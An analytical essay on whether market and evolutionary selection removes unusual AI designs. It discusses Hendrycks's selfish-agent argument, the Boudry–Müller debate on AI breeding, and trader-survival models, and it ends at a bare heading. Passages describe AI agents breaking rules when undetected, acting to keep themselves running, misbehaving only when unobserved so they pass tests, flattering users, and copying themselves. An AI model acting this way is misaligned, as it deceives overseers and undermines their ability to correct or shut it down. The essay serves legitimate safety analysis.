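# Whether competition among AI systems filters out unusual designs

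## What the claim says and what selection requires

Developers of AI systems compete for customers, investment and places in published rankings. Many people therefore expect a system that differs markedly from its contemporaries to lose to more ordinary rivals and disappear, much as natural selection removes unfit organisms.

Whether an unusual design survives can depend on where it is used, as two invented cases show. A company sells a customer-service chatbot that answers most questions with another question. Customers cancel, the company withdraws the chatbot, and nobody copies it. Another company trains a model that responds the same way but uses it only in-house, to sort its engineers' bug reports. No customers can cancel, and outside vendors can't bid to replace the model. If the engineers tolerate its questions, the company may keep using it for years.

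### Three strengths of the claim

People who expect competition to remove unusual AI systems may mean any of three things. The most modest, the performance claim, is that competition removes designs that do their job badly. A stronger one, the exploitability claim, is that it also removes designs that are irrational or that others can exploit, such as a purchasing agent that prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and so repeatedly pays a small fee to switch. The strongest, the goals claim, is that competition removes systems with dangerous or alien goals, which people would reject if they knew about them.

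Fitness here is the rate at which people or machines keep or copy a variant in a given environment, and a variant is any version among several that they could keep, copy or drop. The performance claim would be true by definition if "performs badly" meant only "loses users". Once someone measures performance separately from adoption, the claim can be tested and could be false. For example, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that a product can also win adoption by only appearing useful.

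The exploitability claim requires in addition that somebody is there to do the exploiting. The purchasing agent with circular preferences loses nothing if no supplier offers the switches. Nor does selection always favour the behaviour that looks rational in a single agent. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a model in which every member of a lineage chooses between actions a and b, and one event, common to all of them, settles which action pays. Action a succeeds with probability p. Members who chose the successful action leave m offspring each; the others leave none. If a fraction f of the lineage chooses a, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

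log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is largest at f = p. Take p = 0.7. An individual that wanted the most expected offspring would choose a every time, but a lineage of such individuals dies out the first time b succeeds. The lineage that grows fastest makes the worse bet 30 per cent of the time. One that chooses a 95 per cent of the time gives up about 0.32 of log growth per generation, so that it typically multiplies by only 72 per cent as much as the best lineage. The result depends on the common event, and copies of one model that trade in one market could well face such events together.

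The goals claim does not follow from the performance claim, because selection acts only on traits that affect fitness, or that are tied to others that do. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, makes this exact:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the amount of a trait in each variant, w is the variant's fitness, the bars mark averages over the population, and the Δz in the last term is the change in the trait between a variant and its successors. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. Suppose two of ten assistants have an alien goal that never shows in ordinary work. If customers keep all ten at the same rate, the covariance is zero and the share with the goal stays at a fifth. If the goal makes those two more pleasing, so that customers copy them twice as often as the rest, the share rises to a third after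 one round.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) makes the same separation in its notation, using one function for reproductive success and an independent one for outcomes such as human autonomy or control. Close human supervision narrows the gap between the two but does not close it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, observe that people who breed AI systems can judge only the "phenotype", the behaviour the systems display, which limits any test for rare catastrophic failures. More effort does not help when the test is wrong. In an extension of their model, Lo and Zhao give an agent an evaluator with a mistaken target. The more variants the agent generates, the faster it converges on the wrong behaviour, while its measured performance improves. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. This is the model's strongest support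 for the goals claim, but it applies only if the bad goal has consequences that reduce copying.

A defender can also add the premise that people will detect bad goals and drop the systems that have them. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues roughly this. He compares AI with dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient, and expects the same kind of choice to favour helpful AI even in a highly competitive race. That argument depends on the breeder recognising the trait and caring about it, not on rivalry among the dogs.

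### Unusual in architecture, in behaviour or in goals

Nearly all large language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network. A language model built on a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward, would have an unusual architecture. Its users might never notice, since architecture affects them mainly through price and speed. The chatbot that answers questions with questions has unusual behaviour, which its users notice within a minute. An accounting agent would have unusual goals if it processed invoices exactly as its rivals do but acted to keep itself running when given an opening. Customers can only infer a goal from behaviour, and the situation that would reveal it may never come up while they are choosing an agent.

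An AI system's architecture, behaviour and goals can vary largely independently. A recurrent model can behave like any other assistant, and a standard transformer can have a strange goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes dispositions, or character traits, that can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal and still affect how the agent pursues it. For example, an agent could be vengeful while pursuing an ordinary sales target. Evidence that customers punish strange behaviour is therefore not evidence that they punish strange goals.

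### Lewontin's conditions

The standard account of what natural selection needs comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). In a 1985 version, quoted in Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the conditions necessary and sufficient. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats them as a reasonable summary but notes that some philosophers dispute their generality, mostly over the place of chance.

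The three principles don't mention genes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural inheritance, so the principles could also apply to software. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists ways AI could satisfy each one. Prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of parameters) can supply heredity by persisting from one agent to the next. Fine-tuning, merging and rewriting supply variation. Training rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or market performance can create differences in fitness. Hendrycks applies heredity more broadly, to include models trained from scratch, because developers still reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. The Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other, whether or not they reproduce.

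Selection does not require rivalry over scarce resources, which Lewontin calls "not integral to the argument". Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Conversely, Hammond and colleagues say in a footnote that competitive pressure can exist where no adaptation is possible, and then it selects nothing. So competition and selection can each occur without the other. The engineers with the odd in-house model could drop it for a better one, which would be selection without a market. Selection also need not eliminate anything. Lewontin mentions stable polymorphism, in which a population under selection settles at a mixture of types and keeps them all.

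### Where selection can act

Between the first training step and the finished product, an AI system passes several points at which something could weed out an oddity.

| Level | What varies | What or who sorts it | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent within a training run | One set of parameters, step by step | The training objective | The adjusted parameters |
| Choice among checkpoints | Saved versions of a model | The developer | The chosen version |
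| Benchmark ranking | Models from several developers | Buyers and developers who use the ranking | Methods and data behind high scores |
| Customers' choice | Products on sale | Users and firms | Revenue, and a successor product |
| Copying of prompts and agent set-ups | Instructions, tools, memories | Users, programmers, sometimes the agents | The copied text or code |

Gradient descent fits Lewontin's conditions badly. It measures a model's error on a batch of examples, computes which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, and makes all the changes together. There is only one model, so there is no population whose composition could change. Hammond and colleagues liken the process to the development of a single organism, but in the same section they call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in the construction of today's most powerful systems.

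The two descriptions agree under the paper's definition of selection pressures as forces that influence how a system adapts to its environment's demands, and so which characteristics thrive and which disappear. Selection in this sense acts on characteristics within one system. Training weakens tendencies that raise the error and strengthens those that lower it. It can leave in place a tendency that doesn't affect the error, just as selection among rivals can leave in place a trait that doesn't affect competitive success.

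Selection and learning differ in where novelty comes from. In Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the population improves only as better-adapted members become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if such members are rare at first. In their Lamarckian case, individuals learn and pass on what they learn, so the initial rarity no longer matters. Gradient descent is a form of learning. It can make a model more ordinary or stranger without any competition, whether the model is used in-house or sold as a chatbot.

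Selection in the strict sense is a change in a population that happens because some variants last or spread more than others on account of their traits. Among AI systems, it begins with checkpoints, the versions that a developer saves during training. The developer tests several, releases one and shelves the rest, so a large part of the filtering may happen before customers have a choice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans impose the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the current cycles of variation and selection among system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), full models and user prompts fit the breeder scenario, because people define the benchmarks and control what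 gets copied.

Customers can be slow to abandon a product that performs badly. Hendrycks recounts the decline of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft protected by making some websites depend on it and by preventing users from removing it. The browser grew slow, unstable and incompatible with much of the web, and people left, but Microsoft didn't issue the last version until 2022. The episode supports the performance claim and also shows how long a protected product can last. Selection can act very quickly on prompts and agent set-ups, because copying them takes almost no effort. Rana and Singh describe a recent system, Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

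Pressures at different levels can also conflict. In Lewontin's example, the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal hereditary particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, but moulds that carry only the abnormal kind die, and the two forms persist together. Similarly, a checkpoint could top a benchmark but irritate customers, or a popular user prompt could preserve a behaviour that the developer had tried to train away. Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which is copied, from the interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as meeting its environment "as a cohesive whole". A customer judges a whole assistant and keeps or drops all its traits together, including those nobody examined.

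### Four routes to uniformity

If AI systems do come to resemble one another, imitation is a possible cause, as well as selection. Hendrycks mentions the companies that copied TikTok's short clips, whose products became more alike without any of them having to fail. Copying a success resembles selection, since the successful feature spreads because of what it does. But a developer may also copy a market leader out of caution or fashion, before anyone has tested whether the feature helps. An unusual design then disappears without having been outcompeted.

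AI systems can be alike because they share an origin, without any selection among them. Ten assistants built on one base model are alike on the day they launch. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models. They add that the training data of those models overlap heavily and that models may increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Developers can also make models alike on purpose. Two developers who each train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would do so even if they had no competitors.

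How AI systems came to be alike affects what happens to the next unusual one. If a selective filter made them alike and is still in place, it will apply to that system too. Similarity inherited from a common ancestor offers no such protection, because a newcomer trained on different data by different methods does not share that ancestor.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing similar models at a single point in time cannot show which of these causes made them similar. Better evidence would come from following a set of variants from the beginning, including the ones that developers and users dropped, and measuring the unusual trait before anyone chose among them. The performance claim gains support if weak performers drop out at a higher rate than strong ones, and if that gap narrows when competition weakens. When only a few developers compete, an unusual model may disappear because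 its owner lost a lawsuit or ran out of money, so a single disappearance is little evidence about the effect of the unusual trait.

The natural test of the exploitability claim is to run the same population with and without partners who exploit the flaw. Irrational agents should lose share when those partners are present and keep it when they are absent. If they keep or increase their share in both conditions, the claim fails in that setting.

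The claim about goals requires the most evidence. Researchers would need a test of goals that customers and developers had not already used to choose between systems, and would have to find alien goals less often among the surviving systems than among the discarded ones. Equal rates would count against the claim, and a higher rate among the survivors would suggest that competition favours such goals or something tied to them. A system's long survival is evidence only if a rival could have replaced it. If an odd assistant keeps its users for years when they could easily switch to a rival, that counts against the filter. The in-house model that sorts bug reports has never faced a rival, so its survival doesn't show whether competition filters out unusual designs.

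## How far evolution is a fair comparison

Lewontin's three conditions are general enough to cover bacteria, ideologies and web browsers. A population that meets them can undergo selection, but they don't determine which traits selection will favour. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that selection among AI agents will favour selfishness. On that view, competition does filter AI systems, but it favours the ones people would most want filtered out.

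### From rivalry to selfish agents

Hendrycks expects rivalry among firms and armies to push people into handing decisions to AI. He imagines a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes, and later gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Competitors that resist the trend lose ground. As evidence, Hendrycks says that developers accepted less insight into their systems in return for performance at each step from Deep Blue to large language models. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing millions of games, was stronger and could learn other games too, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large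 language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not anticipated.

He argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions, and gives reasons to expect them to stay varied. Armies, companies and private users need different agents. A group of different models usually makes more accurate decisions than a single one. Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result from population genetics, implies that a population adapts faster when its members vary more. None of this suggests that competition would reduce AI to one standard design.

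The remaining step is that selfish variants have an advantage. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. Among AI agents, he compares one that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. People will also more readily switch off a system that is easy to deactivate than one built into a company's daily operations, so the second kind of system lasts longer.

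If Hendrycks is right, selection removes some unusual traits and spreads others until they are common. Where most firms tolerate a little rule-breaking, an agent that refuses every illegal shortcut behaves unusually and would lose out. An agent that acts to keep itself running has unusual goals, but it would spread. Something similar has already happened to architectures. In the 2010s, deep learning, which trains large neural networks, replaced inspectable rules in the field's leading systems, and a leading system built from such rules would now be unusual.

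The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an agent with more options will be copied more. An illegal shortcut helps an agent spread only if the gains exceed the losses when somebody finds out. Hendrycks allows for this, since his less constrained agent takes the risk when the fines don't exceed the profits. The outcome therefore depends on how often people catch such an agent and how they respond, and he estimates neither. He also claims only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, and accepts that worldwide coordination could thwart it.

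### Cowen's demand for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent but offered only a verbal argument, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that most people don't look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to assume that people can give AI systems contracts that reward results, as employers do with staff.

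A simple version of the assumption about pleasing people fits into one line of algebra. Suppose that a selfish variant gets better results, so that customers make 1 + g copies of it for every copy of its ordinary rival. Suppose also that in each round they expose and drop a fraction d of those copies. Relative to the rival, the selfish variant then multiplies each round by

(1 + g)(1 − d),

and it spreads only if d is smaller than g/(1 + g). With a 10 per cent advantage (g = 0.1), customers can stop it by catching a little over 9 per cent of the copies in each round. If it wins twice as many copies as its rival, they must catch half. Hendrycks in effect expects a large g and a small d, and Cowen doubts it, but neither offers figures.

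The contracts are harder to apply to AI. In the theory that Cowen draws on, an employer can get the best possible outcome from a worker who is indifferent to risk, and somewhat less effort from one who dislikes it. In both cases the worker has to value the pay. If an AI system has an alien goal, a customer probably won't know what it wants and so can't offer it the right reward. Cowen adds that people might stop investing in systems that shirk, which would be a form of selection.

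Later formal work includes Lo and Zhao's model of lineages and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), an experiment that evolved prompts in an artificial market.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He begins with the minimal definition, which also covers a farmer breeding cattle, and ends with conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no selector has any aim. We can infer little about what the farmer will produce from evidence that blind selection produces selfish lions.

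They measure how far AI development is from the lions with a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). It places each evolving population in an abstract space, where each axis is one way that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Populations of ordinary plants and animals sit near one corner. Empires are further out because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also further out, because they reproduce without varying. Five of the axes matter for unusual AI designs.

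**Fidelity of copying.** Cumulative selection needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate for complex cells of at most about one per ten billion base pairs per generation. A copied model file is normally identical to the original, so almost all new variants have to come from people or programs fine-tuning, merging or rewriting models. Fidelity can be far lower between generations of models, because a developer may train the successor from scratch. An odd behaviour can therefore persist in every copy of a model but disappear from its successor, even if nobody objected to it. In the formula above, failure to inherit a trait has the same effect as exposure. A trait with a 10 per cent advantage still dies out if more than about 9 per cent of successors lack it.

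Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small genetic steps, although a single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to advance by leaps and wholesale replacements as well as by small steps. Edits to a prompt are often small, whereas a new base model is a leap. When changes are gradual, selection acts on every intermediate stage, but a leap can bring to market a very unusual system that only its developer has tested.

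**Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** A landscape is smooth if similar variants have similar fitness, so that a population can improve by small steps. Boudry and Friederich name this axis but don't say where AI falls on it, and the answer probably differs from one level to another. A slightly slower chatbot loses a few users, but one wrong character in an agent's command can make a whole task fail. For architectures, the landscape may be quite rugged. Suppose a recurrent model loses to transformers now but would beat them after five years of refinement. Blind selection would eliminate this unusual design at once, whereas a patient investor who foresaw its potential could fund the five years of work.

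**Borrowing across lineages.** Animals inherit almost everything from their parents. AI developers also take ideas, code and data from competitors, especially where companies publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection works less well as lines of descent mix. Bacteria are a difficult case for this argument because they swap genes freely and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a possible AI counterpart to this gene swapping, taken from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper, in which a language model predicts which functions it needs to survive, then finds and incorporates the code. Borrowing does change what an observer has to track, because a failed product's odd memory system may survive in three of its rivals, and a count of surviving products would miss it.

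Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the foresight of designers. Aircraft improved partly by trial and error and partly because engineers understood aerodynamics, and AI engineers also have some idea of what a change will do. They also choose which systems to release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought that a learned system that didn't do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out". Boudry and Friederich think even self-improving AI would direct its own development, so the process would still not be blind.

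In AI development, foresight differs from trait to trait. A developer chooses an architecture knowingly and can test behaviour, but has to infer goals. Even when an intelligent person does the selecting, selection is blind to traits that person can't see. An intelligent employer could still favour Hendrycks's law-breaking agent by rewarding profits without checking how the agent earned them.

### Removal needs fewer rounds than adaptation

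An older objection concerns the amount of selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, opened *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) with Perry Metzger's prediction that selection pressure will exist wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that evolutionary biology requires quantitative thinking. A LessWrong summary of the essay lists the conditions for large cumulative effects under the Price equation. Traits and fitness must both vary substantially, and they must correlate strongly for many generations. Inheritance must be accurate, new variation must keep arriving, and a significant fraction of the population must frequently be newly born.

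An AI variant that starts at 1 per cent of a population and has a 10 per cent advantage per round needs 49 rounds to reach half. That takes more than 24 years if each round is a new generation of base models and two arrive each year, but only seven weeks if each round is one day of copying prompts. A starting share of 1 per cent also requires at least a hundred models, and far fewer than a hundred organisations train leading ones.

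Yudkowsky's objection weakens Hendrycks's forecast more than it weakens the belief that competition removes unusual designs. Selection alone takes many rounds of variation and copying to build a complex adaptation, such as a talent for evading shutdown, but it can remove a chatbot that customers hate in one round. A market for leading models could therefore filter out disliked products quite well even if little can evolve in it.

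### What breeders remove, create and overlook

Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI with domestication. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Breeders have deliberately produced fighting dogs, and AI systems that an army selected for lethality would also count as domesticated.

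Breeders remove traits they notice and dislike. People often kill a dog that attacks humans, or prevent it from breeding, so aggression greatly reduces a dog's fitness. AI developers respond to scandals in a similar way. Boudry writes in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges users to leave their spouses, companies will "frantically try to update their models".

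The same mechanism can work in a competitive industry. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines fought for market share. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards, and airlines with poor safety could lose a lot of money. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to early predictions that competing operators would erode standards. These cases show that competition doesn't always favour the dangerous product. But a plane crash is public and investigators usually find the cause, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI agent has concealed a mistake. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because people use it for so many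 purposes and understand so little about how it works.

They answer the worry about opacity by pointing out that people bred plants and animals successfully for millennia without knowing about DNA. But breeding also produces odd organisms. By their own account, potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous varieties because a dormant gene became active again. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated organisms go feral, notes that domestication changes organisms through unintended effects as well as deliberate selection, and can leave them less able to live in nature.

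AI breeding seems to have produced at least one such oddity. Boudry grants that commercial pressure has made AI systems helpful to the point of being sycophantic. According to Hendrycks, this can happen because trainers mean to reward a model for being right but in practice reward it for saying what they believe is right, so a model that repeats their errors does well. Selection by well-meaning people thus spreads a behaviour that most of them would reject if asked. If all assistants come to flatter their users, a blunt assistant will be the unusual one.

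*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's work from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection for playing strength have made chess programs superhuman but no harder to control. The example shows that a system can become more capable without becoming harder to control, but it shows less about a general agent that writes software. Software skills, unlike skill at chess, are also what a system would need to copy itself or bypass a restriction.

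### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues published their paper on evolvable AI in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in April 2026. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral states. Both sides think that AI systems evolving without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues add that such systems could be dangerous even without superhuman intelligence, and their institute gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The two sides disagree mainly about how near such evolution is.

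Boudry discusses two examples from Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, a computer simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no person decides which should succeed. Parasites appeared, followed by parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a recent system for improving coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and runs benchmarks to check whether the result is viable and interesting. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so the system is a case of selective breeding. He is right that people set the criteria, but the criteria are test scores, so an agent with a strange habit can still reproduce if the habit doesn't lower its score.

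Boudry condensed his criticism into a letter to PNAS, calling Müller and colleagues' view of how close the danger is "overstated". They replied in July 2026, repeating that breeders of complex AI must judge by visible behaviour and so may miss rare failures. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, a tester who watches 1,000 sessions has about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If every copy faces such a test in every round and fails if the fault appears, the test barely stops a variant with a 10 per cent advantage from gaining on its rivals. A variant with a 20 per cent advantage still gains almost 9 per cent per round. An agent that misbehaves only when it can tell that nobody is testing it would pass however many sessions the tester watched.

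Unlike dog breeders, AI developers can withdraw or retrain a faulty model for all their customers at once, because copies of a model share its faults. They can do this while they run the model on their own computers, but once they have published its parameters, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always selected on visible traits without understanding what produced them. This is a fair argument that breeding can work, but it doesn't show how well breeding catches rare faults. He also argues that a deployed language model has nothing at stake when it appears to deceive, because its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

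This fits badly with Boudry's own account of domestication. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that deception lowers fitness because AI companies respond by retraining their models and selecting against it. If so, the deceptive tendencies that survive will disproportionately be those the companies failed to notice. This can happen even if the model has no self-interest. Boudry and Friederich's better objection is that selection would need many generations to build up selfishness and deceit, without designers noticing and responding. That counts against a slow evolution of scheming, but much less against training that produces a deceptive system in a single leap, which they set aside as not Darwinian.

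The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues observe that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may select for engagement and criminals for offensive capability. They say that with freely available models, this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, where thousands of farmers with different tastes produced many local crop varieties. He argues that such diversity makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He may well be right, but the same diversity weakens the expectation that competition removes unusual designs, because an AI system that 999 out of a thousand breeders reject can survive with the one who keeps it.

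Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect restriction on evolving AI to favour variants that get around it in the same way. Boudry accepts this for feral AI but expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. As for how near that is, Müller and colleagues cite reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They describe this as an opening for uncontrolled evolution rather than a product of it.

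In a letter published a week after that reply, Rana and Singh said that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They proposed that an assessor check each deployment for the sources of heredity, variation and selection that they list, and for whether the system can start new instances of itself and reach outside resources such as browsers, cloud computers or robots. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and reward models. Release would depend on shutdown tests specified in advance and on conditions such as requiring a person's approval before the system acquires cloud resources.

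Most of these conditions are yes-or-no questions, so the letter leaves the numerical thresholds for others to set. Even without thresholds, the lineage records could provide evidence about selection if they also included the variants that developers dropped.

### Where the comparison holds today

Most AI systems in 2026 resemble farm animals more than wild ones, since people decide which to build, release and copy. Leading models are the furthest from ordinary evolution, because a handful of organisations make them in large, deliberate steps and one company can end a whole line. Customers and developers can remove a model whose behaviour they dislike, but there have been too few generations for this selection to have produced elaborate selfish adaptations. If a leading model has an alien goal, the goal is more likely to have come from training than from competition in the market.

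Prompts, adapters, agent set-ups and modified versions of freely available models come much closer to ordinary evolution. They are numerous, anyone can copy them exactly, and a new round of copying can begin within hours. Developers often borrow from one another, and no single owner can withdraw a popular variant. Selection could change such a population considerably within a year, favouring whatever traits the people copying it reward. But people, or programs they have set up, still do most of the copying, so Tierra, whose programs copied themselves, remains a poor model.

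Like breeders, developers and customers can select only on traits they notice and care about. They will probably remove odd behaviour fairly reliably if it is frequent, visible and harmful to them. They will remove an odd architecture mainly when it makes the product slow or expensive. They can't act against an odd goal that rarely shows, and it may spread if it comes with better results.

This could change in the ecosystem scenario, if AI systems began to copy themselves outside human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or on purpose. An unusual design would then last as long as it could find computers to run on and avoid deletion, even if customers disliked it.

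## Market models: when competition eliminates deviant agents

Unlike a breeder, who has to notice a trait before acting on it, a market may not need anyone to notice, because a firm that keeps losing money closes whether or not anybody knows why. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where traffic will still be moving later. If someone moves the petrol to another road, stranded drivers there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes without any driver changing course.

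Surviving firms can likewise look well adapted only because the others have failed. Alchian compares positive profits to natural selection, innovation to mutation, and imitation to heredity. Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that economists may assume firms maximise profit because the assumption "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). The general form of this idea, the market selection hypothesis, is that markets select for firms and investors who act as if they were rational, whatever they intend.

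Alchian argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones, and only has to beat its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, where the award goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". A clumsy AI system can therefore last for years if its rivals are clumsy too. Alchian also gave luck a large role. If enough firms start out, a few could last a hundred years by chance alone, so we can't judge a firm's merits from its long survival without knowing how many started. He added that people judge those who depart from custom by results, calling them innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail.

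Blume and Easley review later work on firms, which supports Friedman only under narrow conditions. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson found that profit maximisers come to dominate if firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices stay fixed and all firms have the same technology. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) showed that when profits are uncertain, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. A different rule gives the best chance of survival. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones when prices respond to the firms' growth, because which firm is more profitable then depends on who currently holds the capital.

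### What a false belief costs

The most exact results concern traders. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) begins with an event that has two outcomes and repeats indefinitely, such as a coin toss. Before each toss, traders can buy one claim that pays out on heads and another that pays out on tails. All traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor β, a number below 1 that measures patience. Each trader therefore saves a fraction β of its wealth each round and divides the savings between the two claims in proportion to its beliefs, so a trader that gives heads a probability of q puts a fraction q of its savings into the heads claim.

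If that claim costs c, a head multiplies the trader's wealth by βq/c. It multiplies the wealth of a rival who knows the true probability p by βp/c. The price and the discount factor cancel in the comparison, so a head multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to its rival's by q/p, and a tail multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Since heads come up with probability p, the expected change in the logarithm of relative wealth per toss is

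p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = −D(p‖q).

D(p‖q) is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true probability p and the belief q, and it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A trader with a false belief therefore falls behind an accurate one at an average rate of D(p‖q) per toss, and in the long run its share of the market's wealth goes to zero. In Lo and Zhao's model, the 0.32 of log growth that one lineage lost by favouring one action too heavily was also a relative entropy.

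Suppose an AI trading agent bets on a fair coin (p = 0.5) but believes the probability of heads is q = 0.6. Its behaviour is unusual because it bets more on heads than its rivals do. The penalty is about 0.0204 per toss. A head multiplies its relative wealth by 1.2 and a tail by 0.8, so one of each leaves 96 per cent. On the median path, its relative wealth halves after about 34 tosses, with 17 heads and 17 tails. If it started level with a rival, it would still have a 30 per cent chance of being ahead after 34 tosses by the exact binomial calculation, or 28 per cent by a normal approximation.

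Small errors last much longer. With q = 0.51, the penalty is only 0.0002 per toss, and the agent's relative wealth takes about 3,500 tosses to halve. Lo and Zhao show that for small errors the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error a tenth as large persists about a hundred times as long. If each agent makes one bet per working day, an agent with q = 0.6 loses half its relative wealth in seven weeks, while one with q = 0.51 takes about fourteen years, longer than most AI products stay on sale.

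The penalty also depends on who else is trading. In this market, the price of each claim is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and wealth moves towards traders whose beliefs fit the outcomes better. Blume and Easley prove that wealth shares change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Prices therefore become only as accurate as the beliefs of the most accurate trader, and they stay wrong if every trader is wrong.

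Several mistaken traders can also survive together. Suppose one agent believes that a fair coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, another believes 60 per cent, and no trader knows the true odds. Their errors cost the same, so wealth shifts back and forth between them and neither disappears. When an event has more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' can disappear while those with more extreme beliefs survive, even though its average penalty is no larger than theirs.

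### Learning, patience and goals

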